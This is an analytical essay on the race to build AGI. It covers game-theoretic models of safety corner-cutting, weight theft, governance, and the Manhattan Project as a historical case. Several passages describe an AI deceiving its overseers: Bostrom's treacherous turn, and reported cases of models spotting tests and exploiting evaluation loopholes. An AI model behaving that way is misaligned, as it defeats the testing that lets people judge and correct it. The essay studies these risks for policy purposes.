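# Racing to build AGI: can a fast, careful developer or global governance prevent unsafe deployment, including by theft?

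## The argument and the two answers to it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a Keep The Future Human essay against building AGI soon, describes a handful of very large private companies racing each other to build it. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. The order in which developers get there matters because, if the first has left out the safety work, the care the others took may make no difference.

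Developers train a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system does its tasks well. Producing the weights is expensive but running a copy is comparatively cheap, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Distillation is a weaker form of copying that doesn't require access to the weights. It involves training one model on another's answers so that it picks up part of the other's ability.

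Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers are betting that it will stay important, and had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A thief who steals a model's weights also needs compute to run them.

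Deployment means using a system, whether in public or only inside the organisation that built it. A company that uses a superintelligent system only for its own research has still deployed it.

The argument distinguishes careful developers, who would finish the necessary safety work before deploying, from unsafe developers, who would deploy without it. An unsafe developer may be reckless, or it may sincerely think the danger is small. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to cut safety work because a rival may finish first.

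### The premises

1. A superintelligent system may be decisive. Whoever controls it, or the system itself, may be able to overrule everyone else.
2. An unsafe superintelligent system may cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
3. Making such a system safe takes time, on top of the time it takes to make it work.
4. Some developer may skip the safety work and deploy.
5. Someone may steal a careful developer's system and run it without its safeguards.

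If all five hold, one developer's caution does not protect the world, and may even hand the outcome to somebody worse.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out most of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists espionage and theft among the ways a state might acquire a foreign project. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, considered a version in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is much harder to build. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described the developer's dilemma, which is that a developer who moves too fast may cause the catastrophe, while one who moves too slowly may leave someone less cautious to cause it.

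How decisive a superintelligent system would be depends largely on how quickly AI passes from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom's book considers an intermediate case in which the passage takes a year, with nine slow months followed by three very fast ones, because by then the system is doing most of the work of improving itself. A project with a six-month lead finishes the whole passage while its rival is still three months short of the fast part, and for that time it has no equal. If the passage takes decades, several projects go through it side by side and perhaps none becomes dominant. In a comment reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to the book's section on collaboration, the policy researcher Miles Brundage said that several of Bostrom's proposals make less sense if building AI is a long, incremental slog. The speed of progress is still uncertain. Bengio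 and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

One reason someone might deploy an unsafe system, even if it could ruin them too, is that it may look safe. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom describes what he calls the treacherous turn. Researchers test a system in a closed environment, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. But a system with its own goals has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, and loses that reason once nobody can stop it. The system need not have planned this from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor does so by being useful and pleasant, until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor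 happy more reliably. Whether or not a system planned the turn, one would expect good test results before it.

That is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence from actual systems for a more modest worry about tests. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment. This doesn't show that any of those models was biding its time, but it does mean that the tests a hurried developer relies on are weaker than it may suppose.

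In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom pointed out that safety may take extra time because part of the control mechanism may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can build it in advance. In his example, designing, installing and testing that part takes six months after everything else works, and a team in a tight race may lose its lead if it spends that time. Safety could also reduce performance, and he gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

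Brundage doubted that the trade-off between safety and capability is so simple. Customers may reward ethical firms, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be any good. He is probably right about much ordinary safety work, which companies do because it sells. Karnofsky's reply, in effect, is that making a system safe enough to sell may take much less effort, and a different kind, than making one with no hidden risk of global catastrophe. Training away the bad behaviour that testers can see is good for business, but it may also teach a system to hide what it would do if nobody could stop it. So commercial pressure may shorten the extra safety time, but there is little reason to expect it to eliminate that time.

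Bostrom expected some developer to skip the safety work mainly because the more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. *Superintelligence 28* contains a fair objection. A developer gains nothing from winning the race if it destroys the world, so self-interest should lead it to take some precautions, though perhaps fewer than everyone else would like. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this trade-off between winning and safety mathematically. However, self-interest only restrains developers who believe in the danger, and one that thinks the risk is negligible will still skip the work.

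Theft makes matters worse because an unsafe developer no longer has to be able to build a superintelligent system, only to break in or bribe somebody. Stolen weights also come without some safeguards, such as the staff and software that monitor what the model does. Karnofsky observed that commercial projects normally need reasonable protection against hackers, but not the ability to withstand a well-resourced state. A developer that buys only the security its business requires is therefore likely to buy too little.

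### Speed and governance

One answer is that a careful developer should move fast enough to stay ahead and use its lead for safety work. This assumes that the lead is longer than the safety work takes and that the developer can keep its weights secure. It also assumes that the developer really is careful, which is hard to establish because every competitor has a motive to believe this about itself. Karnofsky warned that it would be easy to be biased towards thinking that one's own systems are safer than other people's and should therefore go first. He also noted that impressive results can spur less cautious developers to race harder. If that happens, the careful developer will lose some of the lead it gained by hurrying.

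The other answer is that governments should agree on rules that stop or slow the race. This requires governments to take the danger seriously before it arrives, and the rules have to cover every developer that could matter. The parties also need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement, and some way to act against a party that breaks it. Karnofsky sketched a route in which companies first commit to safety tests, governments then turn the tests into regulation, and enforceable treaties follow, with states watching for undeclared projects that use huge amounts of compute. *Superintelligence 28* reports Bostrom's view that collaboration is best started early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, but that few people regard the project as important at that stage.

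The two answers can be combined, and people who favour one often want some of the other. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ordered scenarios by how much political will they would require. He estimated that strong international cooperation would give about ten years for safety work, a lead secured by the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% in the cooperative case to 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between years and months is more useful because it suggests how much more time an agreement might provide than a head start.

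### A calculation

The calculation below is this report's own illustration of how the two answers are related. Its figures are examples, not estimates.

Start the clock on the day the careful developer finishes training its system. Let S be the safety time, the extra months it needs before it can deploy safely. Let L be its lead, the months until the unsafe developer has a comparable system of its own. Without theft, the careful developer deploys first if

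$$S < L.$$

Now suppose that a thief copies the weights on that same day and needs A months to put them to use: to find the compute, get the software running and remove whatever safeguards came along. The first unsafe deployment comes by the quicker of the two routes, so the condition becomes

$$S < \min(L, A).$$

Finally, suppose an agreement holds the unsafe developer back by G months. If it covers both training new models and running stolen ones, it adds G to the right-hand side:

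$$S < \min(L, A) + G.$$

If it covers only training, it lengthens L and leaves A alone, and the condition is S < min(L + G, A).

If a careful developer has a nine-month lead and needs six months for safety work, it has three months to spare without theft. If a thief can have a stolen copy running in month two, the developer is four months short, because its safety work doesn't end until month six. It would still be four months short with a lead (L) of 24 months. An agreement that covers stolen models closes the gap if G exceeds four months, but an agreement that covers only training never closes it, however long it lasts.

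Security enters the inequality the same way. If the developer's defences keep the thief out for some months after training, those months add to A, and in this example they too must come to more than four. So a developer that relies on speed has reason to care more about security than about speed, at least once A is smaller than L. Cutting S would also satisfy the inequality, but a developer that cuts it by leaving out necessary work becomes the unsafe developer.

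Nobody knows these quantities well. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release, is relevant to how long real leads last. S is probably the hardest to estimate, because a system that passes its tests may still be unsafe, and the developer decides whether it has done enough safety work while under pressure to stop.

### What deploying first leaves undone

The inequalities cover only who deploys first. Deploying first doesn't make the unsafe developer's system safe, so the case for speed also assumes that the careful developer can use its lead to become able to stop that system or withstand it. In the example without theft, the careful developer deploys in month six and the unsafe developer still finishes in month nine, which leaves the careful developer three months to do this.

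Withstanding dangerous AI means using safe AI for defence. Karnofsky wrote that safe AI could find and patch security holes before a hostile system exploits them, speed up safety research, produce demonstrations of danger that might persuade other developers to slow down, and watch for dangerous projects. If safe systems are already in wide use, a dangerous one of similar power should find it harder to make money, win allies or break into anything.

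This works only if defence can keep up with attack, and it may not. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. With many independent actors, somebody would probably release it eventually, whether by accident, in a war, or through blackmail gone wrong, and it is not clear that a safe superintelligence in one company's data centre would prevent that. He is also not much reassured by the idea that many AIs would hold each other in check. Copies of one design may share a flaw, and competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

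If safety measures also make a system slower, the developer of a safe system may finish first and still lose its lead when a faster, unsafe one arrives. Bostrom thought the situation could be saved if the lead were long enough for the front-runner to rely on a less efficient system while it brought about global coordination that would permanently prevent worse systems from launching, or from winning out if they did launch. But this plan still depends on global governance, arranged late and by whoever happens to be ahead. The front-runner could instead stop its rivals by force or sabotage, but that would require the rest of the world to trust it a great deal.

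The number of rivals also matters. L measures the distance to the nearest unsafe developer, but there may be others behind it. In the world Bergal described, where a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI, stopping the nearest one achieves almost nothing, because the same problem returns with the next. An agreement that expires after G months has a similar weakness, because the race resumes when it ends unless someone has used the delay to find a lasting way to stop or survive unsafe systems.

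## A mathematical model of the race, and tests of it

The condition S < L treats the safety time as fixed, but a developer in a race can decide how much of the safety work to do. Armstrong and colleagues modelled that decision in *Racing to the precipice*, first released as a technical report in 2013. Several later modelling papers build on their work or dispute it.

### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team also picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's system, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

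The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, which can be read as time. If the full safety work takes ten months, a team that skips all of it gains ten months, and a capability lead of 0.6 is a six-month head start. The number μ then measures how widely the teams differ in capability compared with what they could gain by skipping safety work. When μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, so the winner depends on how much safety work each team skips, and they end up taking no precautions.

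Armstrong and colleagues give a team a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. They call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the safe AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the position of AI researchers at the time. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that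 case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

This holds when μ is below en. If μ is larger, every team chooses total safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Now let each team know its own capability x but nobody else's. The same balancing gives

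$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1},$$

up to a maximum of 1. A weak team cuts more because it would seldom have won anyway, so the extra danger seldom costs it anything. The most capable team still always wins, which means that the risk comes from races where even the best team is weak. Averaging over all possible capabilities, and writing k for en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)k} \ \text{ if } \mu < k, \qquad \frac{k^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} \ \text{ if } \mu \ge k.$$

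If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best team and the second matters. Call it Δ. The best team wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, again up to 1. To see why, imagine the second team trying to overtake. It would have to set its safety below the leader's by more than Δ, so it could expect at most s − Δ from winning. By letting the leader win it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any more careful than that, overtaking would pay. The overall probability of disaster, when μ is at least e, is

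$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \frac{(\mu - e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}.$$

Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1. Without information, en is also 2, so both teams choose total safety and the risk is zero. With private information k is 2 and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 33%. With public information it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%. The formulas give these figures for larger fields and milder rivalries, all at μ = 2:

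| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

With more teams, there is usually one close behind the leader. The average gap between the best two teams is two thirds with two teams and one third with five. Under private information, extra teams can still lower the risk when μ is large, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to influence the number of teams, and they suggested reducing enmity through shared technology and joint projects.

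### When knowing more raises the risk

The model's most surprising result is that risk rises from left to right across the table. In the rows with e = 1, a team that knows it has the highest possible capability picks the same safety level as a team that knows nothing, and every weaker team picks a lower one. So learning its own capability can only make a team less careful. Public information, such as published capability scores, adds another danger, because even a very capable leader takes risks if the runner-up is close.

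Having no information is always safest in the model, but public information can be safer than private information when both μ and e are low. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 50% with no information, 67% with public information and 78% with private information.

A more serious objection is that in this model even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) made the outcome depend partly on luck. They found that when capabilities are revealed, rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In a 2022 draft of that work, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. When luck matters more, cutting corners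 does less to improve a developer's chance of winning, and public information is often safer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. Under its formulas, the value of racing depends heavily on how much luck affects the outcome. If the countries are evenly matched and one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning is about 82% when technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale) and about 54% when it is high (1.0). When uncertainty is high, racing therefore adds danger but barely improves the racer's odds.

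Secrecy also looks worse once developers can watch each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can keep each other to a slow pace, but see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that speeds up build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes speeding up more attractive. The 2013 model has only one round of choices, so developers cannot sustain such an agreement in it. Its case for ignorance therefore applies only where developers have no agreement to protect.

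### A lead that a thief can shorten

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider theft, but their public-information rule extends to it easily. If the leading team is 0.6 ahead and enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If it then expects the second team to steal enough of its work to cut the gap to 0.1, it lowers its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. On the ten-month scale, the time it believes it has for safety work falls from six months to one. At an enmity of 0.5, the same expectation raises the risk from zero to 80%.

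In this case, the team that used to be careful causes the disaster. A theft that the leader did not foresee would do less harm in the model. The leader would keep its safety at 0.6, the thief would win by setting its own just below 0.5, and the risk would be about 50%. I don't put weight on the exact figures, but the comparison suggests that fear of theft can do damage even if no theft takes place. It also gives a developer a reason to want security that works and that its staff and rivals believe in.

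### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when that description fits.

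The model is a game between two countries, each of which chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives V₁, while the other receives V₂. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose K, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

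A country that accelerates alone improves its prospects by (0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) and pays K. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5 - x)(V_1 - V_2) > K.$$

If K is larger than the left-hand side, it becomes a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. With V₁ = 100, V₂ = 20 and x = 0.25, the left-hand side is 20, and a country's expected payoffs are:

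| What happens | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| It keeps the baseline pace alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At K = 10, accelerating is better for a country whatever its rival does. At K = 30, it is better only if the rival accelerates too. So a greater danger makes an agreement possible, but a country will still race if it doubts that its rival will hold back.

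*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing racing with not building superintelligence at all. If winning has value W, a disaster does harm D and the winner loses control with probability q, then racing against a rival that has stopped is worthwhile only when (1 − q)W exceeds qD. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of losing control. Above that, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is sure the other will too. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, but it matters to a country that can't tell whether its rival has stopped, so the post treats verification and assurance as the hard part.

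Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation unravels from the end: nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on. Here nobody knows which round is the last. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the interim return when both countries keep the baseline pace, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country must pick one pace and stay with it, mutual restraint is stable when

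$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5 - x)(V_1 - V_2) - K\Big] < C - F.$$

With the figures from the K = 10 column, the bracket equals 10. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, restraint must yield about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, it must yield 10 more. The requirement is easier to meet if countries can punish each other, for instance by keeping to the baseline pace until the other accelerates and then accelerating permanently. With this threat in place, if AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any one round, the interim return from mutual restraint only has to exceed the return from mutual acceleration. An agreement is thus easiest to keep while AGI seems far off, which supports Bostrom's advice to start early. Punishment also requires that each country can detect when the other accelerates.

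Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications, among them that the countries share one view of the dangers and that the loss is the same whether one or both accelerate. More important for the case for speed, both countries in their game suffer the full loss K if either accelerates, even when the careful country gets AGI first, whereas in the 2013 model a careful winner protects everybody. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, as in the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues, where the losers' systems also contribute to the danger. The more they contribute, the riskier the race, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the precautions of the others.

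### Ruin that everyone shares

In RAND's game, a large enough danger makes restraint possible. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that once a race has begun, the size of the danger does not affect who deploys or when.

Tan's model has a leader, who deploys AGI, and a follower, who does not. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and produces value V, of which the follower gets a share q and the leader the rest. With probability 1 − π it ruins both of them, at a cost of D each. Their expected payoffs are

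$$\text{Leader: } (1-q)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{Follower: } q\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

A player that fears its rival will deploy compares leading with following. The term for ruin is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2q)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − q)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because a player there would rather deploy than follow but expects to lose by deploying.

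Suppose I = 10, D = 1,000, π = 0.8 and the winner takes everything. Each player prefers to lead once AGI is worth 12.5, although it isn't worth deploying until it is worth 262.5. Doubling D leaves the first threshold at 12.5 and raises the second to 512.5, so greater danger only widens the range of values in which players prefer to lead even though AGI isn't worth deploying.

A nuclear standoff differs from the AI race because a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive. Tan also argues that a smaller AI disaster would not stop the race, since it would leave the reward for winning intact.

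The cancellation is correct, but it assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. RAND's game has the same cancellation. When a country's rival is already accelerating, K appears on both sides of the country's choice and drops out. The two papers therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a developer can reasonably believe that its rival will wait. Tan agrees, describing the RAND model as one of the moment before the race begins. Fudenberg and Koh's result is closer to RAND's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as showing that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research itself creates the danger, so slowing down makes a firm safer, which is not true of Tan's follower.

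Tan's treatment of developers who think they are careful is more troubling for the case for speed. If a developer believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the risk of ruin no longer cancels out when it compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Deploying first now seems to reduce the chance of ruin by 0.1, which is worth 100 in the example, far more than the deployment cost of 10. The developer would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium, and it grows with the danger, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. That reasoning may be sound for a developer that really is safer and cannot stop its rival, but the bias Karnofsky warned of would produce the same premium in a developer that is not safer.

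Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make a developer post capital before it deploys and forfeit it if it has no independent safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would require a sum twice the cost of global ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this, but a smaller sum would still help. The second is to share the prize, and in the example the follower would need a guaranteed 49% of it. Tan thinks verification would calm the race while everyone is far from AGI, but near the end it could show a follower that it is about to lose and prompt it to deploy something unsafe. He would therefore combine verification with prize-sharing.

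### How many firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper, also examines the number of competitors. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm can no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI, which then has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's suicide region, except that here a crowded market creates it. The pressure to race may also help explain why the heads of some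 AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they invest billions in the race, since rules that bind every firm would relieve that pressure on each of them.

Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number. With fewer firms than that, extra resources make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety, but with more firms they make it more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore improve safety when many firms are racing and reduce it when there are only two or three. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. That might work if there were no spying, but it would also concentrate everything worth stealing in a few places.

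Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too. In the 2013 model with public information, a leader that is more careful than its lead allows loses to the second team. If the Bueno de Mesquita model is more accurate, a careful developer could gain time for safety work by visibly slowing down, provided that its rivals believe it and nobody steals its system in the meantime.

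### An experiment with people

All of these models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behaved in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for studies. Many ran out of time or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis covers 338 people, with an average age of 28.5.

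Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Throughout, players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

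Unsafe choices carried a danger for the winner alone. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the proportion of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. The last column below gives the expected earnings of two who always chose Unsafe:

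| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference (an effect size, Cohen's d, of −0.03). They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

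They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted. This group played Unsafe somewhat more than the 60% and 90% groups (d of 0.34 and 0.32), and both differences only just reached statistical significance. But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the effect of the maximum risk was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

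The findings in the paper's title and summary come from exploratory analysis. The clearest is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a simple regression and about 1.9 times as high in a fuller one. But in the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect which people happened to play together.

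The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in another. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, and those ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Participants whose first choice was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe later.

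To explain the pattern, the researchers simulated a population of players who adopt successful strategies. At low risk, always choosing Unsafe did best. At medium risk, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. At high risk, it was to open with Safe and then copy the opponent. The simulation fitted the data best when the simulated players chose almost at random, so it only roughly describes what the participants did.

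The experiment shows that many people will take a large personal risk to win a small race, but not that competition makes them do it, because every participant had a rival. It also doesn't test the models in which a disaster ruins every player, since a reckless winner harmed only himself and two reckless players earned more in each round than two careful ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with frontier language models as the players and extends it to more than two companies. The language models chose more extreme policies than people did.

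### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a developer chooses one level of safety, or one pace, and keeps to it. A real company may become much more careful if its leaders decide that the next system is dangerous, or less careful if it runs out of money. The models also treat a country or a company as a single decision-maker that knows how dangerous its own system is.

The most important omission from the models above is theft. In them, a player gets ahead by being more capable, by cutting corners or by luck, and no player can steal what another has built. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical paper, points out that operations less ambitious than stealing model weights could also take away much of a developer's lead, and that AI systems may change how much expertise a thief needs.

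Adding theft would change the models in different directions. If a country expects to copy the winner's AGI afterwards, it loses less by coming second. In RAND's game, that narrows the gap between V₁ and V₂ and so weakens the incentive to accelerate. In Tan's, it works like a shared prize. Theft before deployment has the opposite effect, because it shortens the leader's Δ and leaves less time for safety work. It also creates a second system, and the models in which only the winner's system counts cannot represent one.

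*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state that is behind in a race will use a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Under those conditions, the leader's advantage both restrains the laggard and gives time for safety work. A successful theft removes both protections because it in effect lets the laggard catch up at once.

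## The atomic bomb: a lead, a theft and a failed plan for control

In the 1940s the United States raced to build the atomic bomb, lost much of the design to Soviet spies, and offered to hand the technology to an international authority before any other country had it. One case can't establish a rule, but this one provides figures for the size of a lead and how much theft shortened it.

### The race against Germany

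By the start of the Second World War, physicists around the world knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. Britain began the first concerted programme, and the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union followed. Britain later merged its effort into the American programme, the Manhattan Project, which tested a bomb in July 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines this history for lessons about technologies such as AI.

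Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but Germany was never close. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the work. The physicists who carried on had modest funds and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The Allies went on preparing for the worst. Makhijani cites an August 1943 status report from the project's Military Policy Committee, which suggested that Germany might have a usable bomb before the United States if the war ran unduly long. An article from the Federation of American Scientists (1994) maintains that British scientists had learned by that summer that Germany would not get a bomb, and that the Americans did not accept what little the British passed on. The article is a polemic against the project's leaders, so it needs some caution, but the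 disbelief is easy to understand, because wrongly dismissing the German programme risked losing the war, while wrongly fearing it risked mainly money and effort.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, after it became evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had remarked over dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Most of the colleagues who shared Rotblat's concerns told him they were staying because they were curious whether the calculations would prove correct. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. According to Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history, Rotblat did not publish the story until 1985 and left out personal matters, including that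 his wife was trapped in occupied Poland.

Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project carried on, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

For about three years, the Americans were racing a rival that had largely dropped out. In the 2013 model, mistakenly believing that a rival is still racing is enough to make a leader cut its precautions. Joining the race was still reasonable in 1941, since Germany did have a programme and outsiders could not tell how far it had got. It is more worrying that the project continued after its original reason had gone, because by then there were other reasons to continue. A developer that intends to race only until it is sure of its lead may find it just as hard to stop.

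### A four-year lead, and what the spies took from it

The Americans overestimated Germany and then underestimated the Soviet Union. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, made the earliest forecast, which was among the best. They advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Most later forecasts were longer. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast of a Soviet bomb in about 1951, and quotes the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton, who said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

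The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, writes that the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 possible but unlikely. Its analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. They had overlooked secret reports about eastern Germany's production of purified calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal.

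The analysts also did not know how far Soviet intelligence had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, as a member of the British team. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he admitted that he had spied since 1942. The Nuclear Museum reports that he supplied secrets of the American project through a courier and also passed on detailed information about the hydrogen bomb. The New York Review of Books cites the historian David Holloway's view that another source, the British official John Cairncross, almost certainly gave the Soviets an early British report that a bomb was feasible. Decrypted Soviet cables exposed Fuchs in 1949, and the British arrested him in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test.

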